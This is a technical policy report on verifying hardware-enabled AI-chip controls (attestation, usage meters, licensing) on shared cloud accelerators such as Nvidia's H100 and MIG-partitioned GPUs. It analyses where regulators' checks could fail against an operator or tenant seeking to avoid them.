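# Verifying hardware-enabled controls on AI chips shared by cloud tenants

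## What attestation can prove about a control on a shared chip

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of the firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) and other software it has started. A bank can use attestation to refuse connections from computers in an unknown state, and a cloud customer can use it to check a rented machine before sending it private data. Policy researchers have proposed also using it to check that accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, carry controls that a government or a treaty requires.

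O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function in AI hardware that serves a policy goal. Some of these mechanisms would need new silicon, while others could be added to existing chips through a firmware update. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress may soon pass, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. In early December 2026 the bill won the last approval it needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee text from March that accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms and lists periodic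 on-site audits among the options. Commerce could therefore choose a mechanism that involves no attestation.

### The main kinds of control

Location verification uses a chip's reply time to estimate where the chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server.

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a cryptographic permit that covers a fixed amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it slows down or stops until the operator (the company that runs the machines and rents them out) obtains a new permit.

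Usage metering records the chip's activity, such as arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory, in a counter that the user cannot turn back. Workload reporting produces a signed statement of facts about a particular job, such as the size of a training run or the exact code and model that ran.

These ideas are at different stages of development. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identified country-level location checks as something policymakers could implement immediately. On-chip metering is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies it as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) found that existing hardware lacked the firmware needed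 for workload reports.

Licensing restricts the chip directly, while the other controls supply information that someone else has to act on. The operator or its customer may gain by removing any of these controls, so a verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, needs evidence that the control is still there.

### How a chip attests to its firmware

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker gives each chip a secret key that ordinary software cannot read and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key and the unchangeable code that runs first at power-on form the root of trust. No earlier component can check them, so the verifier has to rely on the maker's word that they are sound.

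At power-on, the first code to run loads the next piece of firmware. Under secure boot, it checks the maker's signature and refuses firmware without a valid one. It can also measure the firmware by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. The newly started firmware then measures the next layer before handing over control, and so on up the stack. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, stresses that a layer must not be able to alter the record that the layer below made of it.

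Many designs achieve this with a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. If the register holds the value R and the next component has the hash h, the hardware computes

R′ = H(R ‖ h)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Code that starts late cannot erase the trace of what started before it.

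Secure boot checks the firmware's signature, which shows only that the maker approved the firmware at some time. The maker may also have signed an old version with a known security hole. The measurement identifies the exact version, so a verifier can use it to detect an old version that secure boot would accept. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) advises verifiers to treat older versions as insecure once a flaw in them is known and the maker has patched it.

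To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it, usually with a second key that the factory key has certified. The verifier then follows the certificates back to the maker and checks the signature. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with reference values, the published hashes of approved firmware. A verifier might accept any hash in a set, such as the hashes of the last three releases.

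Birkholz and colleagues give the participants in attestation standard names. The chip is the attester, which produces evidence. The verifier judges the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result, perhaps by releasing data or renewing a licence. An endorser vouches for the attester's keys, and a reference value provider publishes the approved hashes. One organisation can hold several roles. A regulator that examines the evidence itself is both verifier and relying party. If a chip maker is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier, the regulator receives little more than the maker's verdict.

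Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a hardware key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without possessing a chip. Attestation thus moves trust from the operator to the maker, which suits most cloud customers but is harder for a government to accept when the maker is based in a rival country.

The following exchange is invented. A regulator requires firmware that contains a usage meter, and the chip's maker has published the hash of the approved version, 9F3A. (Real hashes run to 64 hexadecimal digits or more.) An operator obtains a test build with the meter switched off, which the maker once signed for its own engineers. Secure boot accepts the build because the signature is genuine. The regulator sends the nonce 5127, and the chip returns a signed report containing that nonce and the test build's hash, B81D. The signature and nonce are correct, but the hash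 does not match the approved version, so the regulator rejects the chip.

The operator might send Monday's report, from when the chip still ran the approved firmware, but that report contains Monday's nonce. The operator might instead change B81D to 9F3A in Tuesday's report, but this breaks the signature, and only the chip holds the key to make another. The operator could also pass the nonce to a different chip that does run the approved firmware and return that chip's genuine report. A regulator that accepts any chip with the maker's certificate would accept that report. To prevent this, the regulator has to keep a list of the individual chips' keys and know which chip it is checking.

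### Three ways to share an accelerator

A tenant is a customer who rents computing from the operator. In the simplest arrangement, tenants take turns renting whole GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common accelerators). The operator gives one tenant's virtual machine the entire physical chip, which is called passthrough, and takes it back when the rental ends. A control has to stay in force through each handover, and an attestation report from one rental is poor evidence about the next.

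An operator can partition one GPU so that several tenants use it at the same time. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide a chip into as many as seven separate instances. The verifier then has to know whether an attestation report describes the whole chip or one instance, and whether a meter counts the work of all the instances or only some of them.

Users also share a chip when one program serves them all, as when a company runs a language model on its GPUs and thousands of people send it prompts. These users don't rent the hardware, and the useful thing for them to check is the program. Checking it requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator's software cannot read or change. A TEE can in principle let an outsider confirm which model produced a given answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models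 in use, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered this protection through its model interface, although both companies sell TEEs for customers' own software.

Tenants who rent the hardware directly may be no better off. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, report that many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no access to the maker's attestation. They built a substitute that needs no key from the maker: a small program times memory reads from each of the chip's processors, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. On Nvidia's B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, reads that cross between them take 30 clock cycles longer. The method checks whether the tenant still has the same chip, of the class the operator billed for, in roughly the advertised place. It does not identify the firmware,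 so it is of limited help to someone looking for a meter or a licence check.

### Who distrusts whom

Commercial attestation for AI chips grew mostly out of confidential computing, in which the tenant distrusts the operator. The tenant typically runs a confidential virtual machine, which a TEE in the CPU protects, and requests a report before loading any secrets. The tenant also chooses the software and wants the report to be accurate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for data centres that hold valuable model weights, follows this pattern. Accelerators sign their boot measurements with hardware-protected keys, so a data provider can check the measurements without trusting the host computer.

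A regulator or treaty inspector may trust neither the cloud operator nor the tenant. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most work on chip security aimed to protect users, whereas in governance the users could be the attackers. The operator and the tenant may be the same company, or may both benefit from hiding a large training run. The inspector has no virtual machine of its own on the chip, so its nonce and the chip's report both pass through the operator's network. The operator cannot forge the report, but it can delay or refuse the exchange.

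The operator also has physical access to the chip. A cloud company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to take its own GPUs apart, and commercial designs reflect this. CNAS found that commercial mechanisms do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Gloria Z thinks a state that wants to break a treaty could fairly easily extract keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

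How much this matters depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three kinds of attacker: those who spend little and are very afraid of being caught, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend very heavily and don't care about being caught. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and need not make it impossible. That seems a reasonable target against an opponent who fears exposure, but it would help much less against one who has already decided to leave the agreement.

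Confidential computing hides a tenant's data from the cloud operator, but the same isolation also hides the tenant's work from an inspector. Gloria Z is nonetheless optimistic, because an inspector can request the same attestation that a user's software requests and review the same published code. If that code contains the required logging and safety filters, the inspector can check compliance with the rules without seeing prompts or other tenant data. On this view, commercial demand for private AI services would pay for much of the technology that governance needs. This is a good argument about the attested program, but it leaves open what else the hardware is doing.

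### Presence, persistence and coverage

A valid attestation report can establish that a control is present without establishing that it is persistent or has coverage. A control is present if it is on the chip, or in the software that governs the chip's use, and is switched on when the hardware takes its measurement. It is persistent if it stays in force afterwards. It has coverage if it applies to all work on the chip, regardless of tenant.

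In another invented case, an operator divides a GPU between two virtual machines, and a regulator requires a program that logs every training job. At nine, the first virtual machine starts with the logger running. The regulator sends a nonce and receives a fully correct report, which shows that the logger was present. At ten, the tenant exploits a flaw in the operating system and stops the logger. A second report at eleven matches the first except for the nonce, because both describe the software as it was at launch. The second virtual machine has been running since nine with no logger at all. The first machine's report contains nothing about it, because the design is meant to isolate the two machines from each other.

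Even proof that a control is present depends on what the measurement includes. If a configuration setting can switch the logger off and the hash omits that setting, two machines can produce identical reports when only one is logging. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely failure, because an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

Requesting reports more often provides only limited evidence that a control has stayed in place. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report recently, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices that store boot-time values until a verifier makes contact, and add that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. A regulator that sends a nonce every minute could collect sixty fresh signatures an hour on hashes from last week's start-up. It would detect a restart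 with different firmware, but not that somebody had stopped a logger since start-up.

The same problem affects meters. Today's accelerators have performance counters for operations and memory traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. A reset changes the count but not the firmware, so the firmware's hash stays the same. Ensuring that a control keeps working therefore requires more than the start-up report, such as fresh measurements while the chip runs, or a counter that no tenant or operator can lower. Another option is a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts the machine unless it regularly receives a fresh, favourable attestation result. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the established uses of attestation. But a watchdog acts only on what the attestation measures, so if that is only start-up hashes, it would also miss the stopped logger.

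Coverage is harder still to prove, because the verifier needs evidence about work that nobody has declared. A complete inventory of the chips helps. For a machine with several attesting parts, Birkholz and colleagues have one lead attester collect the others' evidence and report the layout of the whole, which can show the verifier how many chips to expect. But an inventory does not show how each chip divides its time, and a small hidden share can add up to a lot of computation even if every report on the rest is genuine. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides one per cent of its capacity. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the hidden part reaches 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with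 the dangers of advanced AI.

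## Nvidia H100: a whole GPU rented to one tenant

The H100 is a data-centre GPU for training and running large AI models. Nvidia describes it as the first GPU to support confidential computing, in which hardware shields a tenant's code and data from the operator. In the basic arrangement, the operator passes one whole GPU through to one confidential virtual machine, so a single tenant has the chip until the rental ends. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), this mode supported only one GPU per virtual machine, although a server could host several such pairs at once.

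With one tenant at a time, a control in the GPU's firmware would apply to everything that tenant runs on the chip, so coverage is less of a problem than on a divided chip. It is harder to tell whether the H100's attestation report would show that the control is present, and how long the report stays accurate.

Nvidia has published only an outline of how the confidential mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Most of the firmware is closed source and runs inside the GPU, where they could not observe it directly. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, swapped in a cryptographic library that recorded calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors, and they passed a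 single GPU through to a confidential virtual machine. They label the parts of their account that are inferred.

### Security engines and the signed boot chain

Several small processors inside the H100 handle its security, separately from the cores that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip and manages its resources. SEC2, a secure processor, decrypts incoming commands and wipes memory, and according to Nvidia's patents it also produces the attestation report. Copy engines move data in and out of the protected memory and encrypt whatever leaves it.

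According to a 2023 talk at Nvidia's developer conference, the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation instead. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account is right. They think the answer doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

On boards that have one, the boot chain begins with an external security controller from the company Microchip. Both this controller and the unchangeable code in the Foundation Security Processor check the signature on that processor's firmware. The next steps involve the driver, the software in the tenant's virtual machine that operates the GPU:

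1. The driver takes two pieces of firmware for the GPU System Processor from its own files and puts them in ordinary system memory.
2. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address of the first piece, along with its hash, public key and signature.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first piece, checks the signature and lets it run.
4. The first piece copies the second, known as the resource manager, into GPU memory and verifies it too.
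5. The GPU System Processor starts running the resource manager.

According to a post on Nvidia's forum, the GPU System Processor then starts SEC2, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

The H100 loads some of its firmware from the VBIOS, which is stored in flash memory on the board, and some from the driver. The operator maintains the board, but in a passthrough rental the driver is in the tenant's virtual machine. A control added to the VBIOS would therefore stay on the board when tenants change, while one added to the driver-supplied firmware would be loaded from each new tenant's driver, in whichever signed version that tenant had installed.

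### Session keys and the firewall

During start-up, the driver and the GPU System Processor perform a handshake under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The handshake gives both sides a master secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 are for eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of data transfer for user programs and the same for the operating system's kernel.

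The operator may be able to read everything sent over the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU and GPU, so the sender encrypts or signs data before placing it in a shared buffer. The GPU then decrypts the data into its compute protected region, which takes up most of its memory. A firewall stops the host machine from reading that region.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU System Processor but leaves message headers and queue pointers readable. An operator could use them to follow the commands' progress, and might reorder, repeat or drop some commands by changing the pointers. Many tenants could accept that, but a licence renewal or meter reading sent the same way would need its own protection against an operator who drops or repeats messages.

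The firewall also covers the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that set how the chip behaves. Normally, an administrator on the host can read and change these through a 16-megabyte window of addresses, but confidential mode hides most of them. To find out how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole window as a prying operator could, four bytes at a time. They ran all 4,194,304 reads once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

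With the mode off, 7.94% of reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. The remaining 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, still returned values.

The scan is good evidence that the firewall works on a large scale, but it cannot show whether a zero came from a hidden register or an empty address. It also tested only reading, so it does not show whether an operator could change any of the 1,042 exposed fields. Gu and colleagues traced one exposed value, which they consider low-risk, to a pointer that moves when the GPU logs a memory fault. They ask Nvidia to explain what the other fields do. A regulator would want the same explanation before trusting a control that reads its settings from registers.

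In confidential mode, Nvidia also disables all the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a tenant is doing. A usage meter that relied on those counters would not work in this mode, so Nvidia would have to give it a separate, protected counter.

### The identity key and the attestation report

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture. By Gu and colleagues' account, only SEC2 can use it. The identity key does not sign attestation reports itself. The GPU derives a second key for that purpose by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. In outline:

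attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

where F is a one-way function. If that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too, even though the chip is the same. The identity key signs a certificate for each attestation key, so a verifier can trace any of them back to a particular GPU.

The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the other three, up to Nvidia's root certificate. Since a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root instead. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

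The report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which are Nvidia's signed lists of reference values. It checks the manifests' signatures and certificates, then compares every record with the allowed values.

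If everything matches, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone does this. The user can also set the ready state by hand, and Google Cloud has its customers do so with a single command after every reboot. The ready state is a useful reminder for a tenant who wants protection, but a tenant with something to hide can set it without checking anything.

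Despite its name, the driver manifest does not cover the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and finding that the check still passed. The reply was that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. If a regulator's control were in the driver, the GPU's report would not be evidence that the control was present.

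Closed documentation leaves other gaps. The records in the manifests have generic numbered names, so an outsider cannot tell which component a hash represents. Gu and colleagues also could not confirm how the closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, protect a tenant's programs and data on their way to the GPU. The most serious gap for a regulator is the lack of access to the firmware's source code. A matching hash shows that the file is the one Nvidia approved, but the regulator would have to see the source code, or take Nvidia's word, to know that the file contains a working control.

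### A usage meter in the firmware

Suppose a regulator requires every H100 to have a usage meter, and Nvidia builds one into the firmware for the GPU System Processor. The meter and the numbers here are invented. Firmware release 12 is the first with the meter, and its hash, 7C40, appears in record 23 of the attestation report. The driver collects the report from inside the virtual machine, so the regulator needs the tenant's cooperation as well as the operator's.

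In the first case, the tenant has installed release 12. The regulator sends a nonce and gets back a report with the nonce, a valid signature, and 7C40 in record 23. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a verification result, shows that the regulator would also learn the driver and VBIOS versions, a device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field covers a meter, so the regulator has to know already that release 12 contains one and that no unmeasured setting can turn it off.

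In the second case, somebody replaces the firmware with a version that lacks the meter. Secure boot blocks the new version if they wrote it themselves. A test build signed by Nvidia may start, but record 23 then contains a different hash, say 19E2, and the comparison fails. Some versions of Nvidia's result also list the mismatched records with their expected and actual values, so the regulator could see that record 23 was the one that differed. If the GPU uses the changed firmware to derive its attestation key, the key will also be different. The key's certificate carries an identifier for that firmware, and the verifier checks it against the report.

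A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated, and fining operators for every mismatch could penalise some of them for legitimate repairs. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings as a possible cause, along with altered hardware or software and malicious activity. It advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the error persists. Repairs can also cause false alarms. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, technicians permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warned that driver versions before 550.127.05 did not recognise this repair and could report an attestation failure.

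In the third case, the tenant installs release 11, which Nvidia signed and published before the meter existed. The GPU starts it normally, and its report correctly identifies release 11. The verifier therefore downloads that release's manifest, and all the records match. Verification passes even though the chip has no meter.

This happens because the standard check tests whether the firmware is a genuine release in good standing, and release 11 is. To catch the rollback, the regulator has to read the version number and reject anything below 12. This rule is easy to write, but the regulator has to write it itself because most of Nvidia's customers have no reason to want it.

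Nvidia can help by withdrawing old versions. If it revokes the certificate behind an old manifest, the verification result shows the revocation, and a certificate on hold produces a warning. Nvidia can also make firmware hard to downgrade. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support downgrading Hopper server firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, but the document does not explain whether the hardware blocks the attempt. Nvidia already has security reasons to retire old firmware. NIST's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a VBIOS bug in eight-GPU Hopper machines that might let a tenant put the GPU into a bad state and deny service to others. But an old release without a meter may have no security flaw, so Nvidia might see no reason to withdraw it unless a law required the meter.

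### From one tenant to the next

The operator controls whether an H100 runs in confidential mode. An administrator sends a command from the host machine or through the server's management controller, and the GPU stores the setting in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. The setting persists across reboots, according to Lenovo's instructions for its servers. A change takes effect only when the GPU next resets.

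At each start, the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory, sets up the firewall and only then opens the connection to the host. The tenant's driver negotiates session keys and fetches a report. When the tenant shuts down, the host resets the GPU and the firmware wipes it again. Gu and colleagues add that SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and clears the memory before anything on the bus can access it. The next tenant should therefore find nothing left by the previous one.

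Because of this reset, a usage meter that kept its count in GPU memory would start again from zero with every rental. An operator could then hide a large job by dividing it among many short rentals, unless someone added up the readings. The meter would have to keep its count in storage that survives a reset and that neither the operator nor the tenant can write to, or send a signed reading to the regulator before each shutdown, which an operator could prevent by cutting the power.

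The wipe at handover also limits how long a report is useful. Monday's tenant may have loaded release 12 and Tuesday's tenant release 11, on the same chip with the same identity key. A verifier needs at least one new report for every rental, so it has to know when rentals begin.

If the operator switches confidential mode off, the H100 works as an ordinary GPU. A control in the firmware, such as a meter, could in principle keep running, because Nvidia has authenticated GPU firmware since the V100, several generations before it introduced confidential computing. But Nvidia built its verification tools for GPUs in confidential mode, so the regulator would lose the evidence they provide. A third setting, for developers, imitates confidential mode but disables its protections and turns on performance counters. According to Nvidia's release notes, attestation fails in this mode, so a regulator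 would notice it.

An operator could also turn confidential mode off between two checks. Suppose the regulator requests one report at 9:00 and another at 10:00. At 9:05 the operator ends the rental, turns the mode off, resets the GPU and starts an undeclared job. At 9:55 it turns the mode back on, resets the GPU again and starts an approved virtual machine. Both reports pass. Nvidia's list of result fields doesn't include a count of resets or the time since the last one, so the two results would not show that the mode was off for fifty minutes.

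A tenant would notice at once, because the reset destroys the session keys and so cuts the tenant's connection to the GPU. The regulator has no session of its own, but it could get similar evidence from an attested program in the tenant's virtual machine that held the session open and reported any break. But a break might mean a hidden job, a crash or a tenant who had finished work. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the host can always deny service. A regulator would therefore need a rule for unexplained gaps, such as counting them as full use of the chip.

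Even without a reset, an attestation report covers only the state that the GPU measured, not what the chip did afterwards. Nvidia recommends regular attestation, but this would catch a change only in a component that the GPU measures again.

### Dependence on the CPU

An H100 cannot provide confidential computing by itself. The tenant's virtual machine has to run on a CPU with a TEE, either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The virtual machine contains the driver that negotiates the GPU's session keys, and anyone who breaks into it gets full control of the GPU's configuration and can undo the protection. A complete check therefore needs a report from the CPU, a report from the GPU, and a way to show that the two belong together.

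CENSUS, a Greek security company, tested confidential computing on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100s (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025). Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU reports together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the testers connected the reports by hand.

The client first sent a nonce to a server program inside the virtual machine. The program created a new encryption certificate and obtained a CPU report containing the nonce and the certificate's hash. After checking the report, the client opened a connection using that certificate, so it knew it was talking to the virtual machine in the report. The program then attested the GPU and sent back a signed result, which the client validated with Nvidia's online service. The client uploaded its work only after this validation.

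The procedure worked, and CENSUS found that the attestation generally behaved as intended. However, the procedure is for tenants. The server program itself generated the nonce for the GPU, so the client's confidence in the GPU report depended on the software that the CPU had measured. A regulator could use the same method only if the tenant agreed to run the regulator's program or one that the regulator had examined.

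CENSUS also tried to reproduce the CPU's measurements independently. It matched one start-up measurement exactly and rebuilt the Intel program that signs CPU reports. Google supplied a tool to check the hash of the virtual machine's firmware, but no source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates virtual machines, so CENSUS could not check the module's hash against its code. A verifier of the whole machine must therefore trust some code from Google and Intel as well as Nvidia, and CENSUS notes that Intel could in principle re-sign altered evidence.

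Neither report covered the GPU driver by default. CENSUS and the forum thread both concluded that the GPU attests to the firmware it runs but not to the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere with the negotiation of session keys. To prevent this, the tenant has to build the virtual machine so that the CPU's measurements cover the driver, for example with a Linux feature that verifies every block of the disk.

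Nvidia's deployment guide specified driver version 550, and the virtual machine crashed when the testers installed version 565. A short list of working versions makes verification easier, but also gives operators a defensible reason to stay on old firmware. CENSUS reports that the testers could not divide the GPU among tenants in confidential mode on this machine and did not find out why.

Intel (2026) has since announced that its attestation service can check a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure, which saves tenants from connecting the reports themselves. But the firmware is still closed, and tenants who use the service must also trust it.

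How much the CPU matters to a regulator depends on where the control is. The GPU signs its own report with a key the CPU never sees, so evidence of a meter in GPU firmware does not depend on the CPU's TEE. A workload logger in the virtual machine or a licence check in the driver depends entirely on that TEE.

### Physical access

Nvidia lists physical attacks among the threats that the H100's confidential mode helps protect against. An attacker who taps the bus between the CPU and GPU sees mostly encrypted data. The memory inside the GPU's package holds unencrypted data, but Nvidia considers it secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Gu and colleagues exclude more sophisticated attacks from the system's threat model, such as opening the package to probe its wiring. They expect such an attack to be difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

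The CPU is the weaker side. Researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access to a server can undermine its CPU's attestation. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025), its security notice about one such result, that it considers such physical attacks out of scope.

Most cloud tenants can accept the exclusion, but a regulator may face an operator willing to attack its own servers. Against that operator, the CPU's report is weak evidence that a logger or licence check is running in the virtual machine. The GPU's report on its own firmware is better evidence, because forging it would require extracting a key from inside the chip. But the regulator would still need inspections or tamper-evident seals to learn whether anyone had tried.

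## Multi-Instance GPU: one chip divided among tenants

Many jobs are too small to fill a data-centre GPU, so renting out only whole chips leaves some capacity idle. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides a chip into instances that run at the same time. Each instance looks like a separate GPU to a tenant's software.

Several tenants can use a divided chip at once, so a report about the chip is no longer about one tenant. Nvidia built its verification tools for GPUs in confidential mode, but its statements conflict on whether a divided chip can run in that mode.

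### How MIG divides the chip

Nvidia's *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (2025) uses an A100 with 40 GB of memory as its example. The chip has eight memory slices of 5 GB each, and every slice has its own memory controllers and part of the cache. It also has seven compute slices, each with about a seventh of the available streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. An administrator can combine slices into instances of only certain sizes. The smallest, 1g.5gb, has one compute slice and one memory slice. A 3g.20gb instance has three compute slices and four memory slices, and a 7g.40gb instance uses the whole chip.

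Each instance also has its own path to memory. Nvidia assigns each port on the chip's internal switch, L2 cache bank, memory controller and address bus to a single instance, so a tenant that saturates its own memory doesn't slow its neighbours. Copy engines and video decoders also go to particular instances. A crash in one instance leaves the others running.

Some combinations of instances leave slices unused. Seven instances of the smallest size use every compute slice but only seven of the eight memory slices. Two 3g.20gb instances use all the memory but leave one of the seven compute slices, about 14% of the processors, idle.

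Nvidia defines an instance as a set of memory, processors and engines. All instances share the chip's security processors, its firmware, the identity key in its fuses and the connection to the CPU. They also share some hardware that improves performance. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that on the GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, all instances share the counters that help decide when to move data from CPU memory to GPU memory.

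Turning MIG on requires administrator rights. Creating and deleting instances normally does too, but according to Nvidia's *Deployment Considerations*, the administrator can delegate those tasks to ordinary users. The administrator may be the operator or the tenant, depending on the setup. On a server without virtual machines, the operator divides the chip and assigns instances to tenants' containers, which separate programs but share one operating system and one GPU driver. With Nvidia's virtual GPU software (vGPU), the operator can give each virtual machine its own instance. In passthrough, one virtual machine has the whole chip, so the tenant can divide it and could sublet the parts.

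Turning MIG on requires a reset on an A100, but the administrator can then rearrange idle instances without another reset. On its MIG product page, Nvidia suggests running seven instances for light work during the day and one large instance for training at night.

### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

MIG is one of several ways to share a GPU. Another is time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same processors. A virtual machine with a time-sliced Nvidia vGPU has its own fixed share of memory but must wait its turn to compute.

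Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once without physically dividing the chip. An administrator can limit each program to a percentage of the processors, but the programs share caches, memory bandwidth and the hardware that schedules their work. An error in one program can affect the others. Nvidia's comparison table lists MPS as having memory protection, but *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) considers it unsuitable for separate tenants because it lacks the isolation between address spaces that true GPU virtualisation provides.

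An operator can combine these methods. MPS works inside a MIG instance, and Nvidia's *What's New in Virtual GPU Software R580 for All Supported Hypervisors* lists support for time-slicing within one. A chip with seven instances may therefore have more than seven tenants, and a verifier cannot assume that an instance has only one user.

### MIG and confidential computing

Nvidia advertises on its product page that MIG can divide a Hopper or Blackwell GPU into up to seven instances, each isolated by confidential computing. Its preliminary specifications list seven "secure tenants" for each of four Blackwell systems.

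In the Nvidia developer forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reported that MIG had worked until they turned on confidential mode, and then the software rejected it as unsupported. A commenter, sbellock, replied that the combination "is not currently supported", despite the advertising. Nothing in the reply identifies sbellock as an Nvidia employee, so it is weak evidence of the company's position. The failed attempt is better evidence, and it matches what CENSUS found on Google Cloud's H100s.

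The conflict may go back to Nvidia's early plans. The user who started the thread linked to a document as the source for the claim, and a later post quoted a passage from it in which MIG divides an H100 among several virtual machines for confidential computing. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user recalled a figure in Nvidia's first white paper that showed several confidential tenants on one GPU, but could not find this arrangement in the newer edition. That edition, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), lists only modes that pass whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, with a footnote that virtual machines do not share the GPUs.

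Nvidia has since stated explicitly, in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), that its confidential modes support neither MIG nor MPS. A few months earlier, Nvidia had written in its release notes that it might enable MPS in a future release, but it did not say this about MIG. The product page may be as recent as the guide, since it mentions the newer Rubin chips. But the guide deserves more weight because it is written for engineers who have to make the system work, while the page is marketing.

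Later releases follow the guide. Nvidia's first full release of its design for confidential containers, in 2026, covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, and the *Release Notes* list only whole-GPU passthrough for all four. *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes an earlier version that also excluded vGPUs, the usual way to give each virtual machine its own instance. Nvidia's current overview of confidential computing covers dedicated hosts, virtual machines and containers but does not mention partitioned GPUs.

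The position on Rubin is less certain. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* includes Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, and the MIG page says Rubin can be divided. But that page's sentence on combining the two features mentions only Blackwell and Hopper. Until Nvidia documents the combination for Rubin, a regulator would be wise to assume Rubin has the same restriction.

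### Dividing the chip or attesting to it

For now, an operator can divide a chip or run it in attested confidential mode, but not both. The operator may also be unable to mix divided and confidential chips on one server, because Nvidia's design for confidential containers requires every GPU on the machine to be in confidential mode.

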